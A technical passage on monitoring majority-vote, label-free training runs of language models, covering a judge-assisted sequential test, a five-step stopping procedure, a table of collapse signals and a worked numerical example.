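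Zhou and colleagues use four such tests together to decide whether an update improved accuracy, worsened it or made no difference worth acting on. Another language model, the judge, first estimates the outcome for every prompt. The method then chooses which prompts to label and uses the labels to correct the judge's errors. If the judge is poor, the method needs more labels, but the risk of a wrong decision does not increase.

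The method does not skip prompts on which the judge is confident. If the judge is 99% sure that only the new version is right, a label showing the opposite would be a large surprise, and the bets must stay small enough to survive it. The more rarely a method labels such prompts, the more weight each of those labels carries. A standard scheme that mostly labels uncertain prompts therefore needed more labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. Zhou and colleagues' method needed fewer labels than every alternative they tried, in simulations and on two question-answering data sets.

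In a label-free run, the model being trained should not also be the judge. Its confidence would be a valid input, but that confidence becomes less reliable as training goes on, so the check would need more labels over time.

The method compares two versions of a model, but a training run produces many. Covering all 210 comparisons between 21 checkpoints would raise the required wealth from 20 to 4,200. Because wealth multiplies with each question, reaching the higher threshold takes only about 2.8 times as many questions. Comparing each checkpoint with the starting model alone would take fewer questions, but it would raise an alarm only after the run had lost all its gains.

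### A monitoring procedure

The procedure below is for majority-vote training on a large mathematics set, with a budget of 1,000 steps. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and its numbers are starting points.

1. Before training, set aside 400 questions like those the model will face, and obtain answers to 200 of them. Record the starting model's majority answers, agreement and answer length on all 400.
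2. At every training step, log answer length, the share of responses with a readable answer, token entropy, agreement and KL divergence. If any of them changes abruptly after the early phase, read some responses and run the next check immediately.
3. Every 50 steps, save a checkpoint. Sample 32 responses to each labelled question and 8 to each unlabelled one.
4. Stop if accuracy on the labelled questions is more than 3.5 standard errors below that of any earlier checkpoint. Also stop if a single answer has become the majority on three times as many of the 400 questions as at the start, and the responses confirm that the model is no longer solving them.
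5. Stop at step 1,000 in any case. Keep the checkpoint with the highest labelled accuracy.

Each signal can detect failures that others miss. Each check takes 8,000 responses, which would add about 31% to the number generated in Shafayat and colleagues' set-up.

| Signal | Failure it catches | Failure it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length and readable answers | Very short, padded or unfinished responses | Fluent wrong answers of normal length |
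| Token entropy | Wording that turns random under majority voting | Confident wrong answers, since entropy also falls in healthy runs |
| Agreement and KL divergence jumping together | A sudden move to a shared answer | A gradual decline |
| Held-out agreement compared with training agreement | Consensus that the model has only memorised | A shift shared by all questions |
| Cross-question answer entropy, or the share of the commonest answer | Shared-answer collapse | Lock-in on different wrong answers |
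| Share of majority answers that differ from the starting ones | Widespread replacement of answers, even by a balanced mix | Wrong answers that led from the start |
| Flip rate on the held-out questions | Contested questions that may be settling wrongly | Wrong answers that never change |
| Accuracy on the labelled questions | Any large fall on questions of that kind | A fall of 1 or 2 points, or one on other kinds of questions |

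Suppose a run produces the following values, with the checks in between left out.

| Step | Held-out agreement | Share of the commonest answer | Labelled accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 3% | 30% |
| 200 | 0.55 | 3% | 40% |
| 400 | 0.63 | 3% | 44% |
| 600 | 0.70 | 4% | 42% |
| 700 | 0.75 | 5% | 39% |
| 750 | 0.78 | 7% | 36% |

At step 600, accuracy is 2 points below its peak. With a standard error of 1.2 points, the drop could easily be chance, so training continues. At step 700, the drop is 5 points, but the changes on individual questions vary more, which raises the standard error to 1.6 points and keeps the drop just below the threshold. At step 750, the drop is 8 points with a standard error of 1.9 points, or 4.2 standard errors, so the trainer stops and goes back to step 400.

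The late alarm wastes 350 steps of computing time but reduces accuracy only slightly, because the trainer kept the earlier checkpoint. The true accuracy at step 400 is probably slightly below 44%, since the trainer chose that checkpoint for its high score on these same questions. Measuring it without this bias would require new labelled questions.

Without labels, the trainer would have had no firm reason to stop at step 750. Held-out agreement had risen throughout, and the most common answer was still the majority answer on only 28 of the 400 questions. If that share crossed the threshold at step 850, the trainer would go back one checkpoint and keep the model from step 800. Unless accuracy had recovered by then, that model would be at least 8 points less accurate than the one from step 400.
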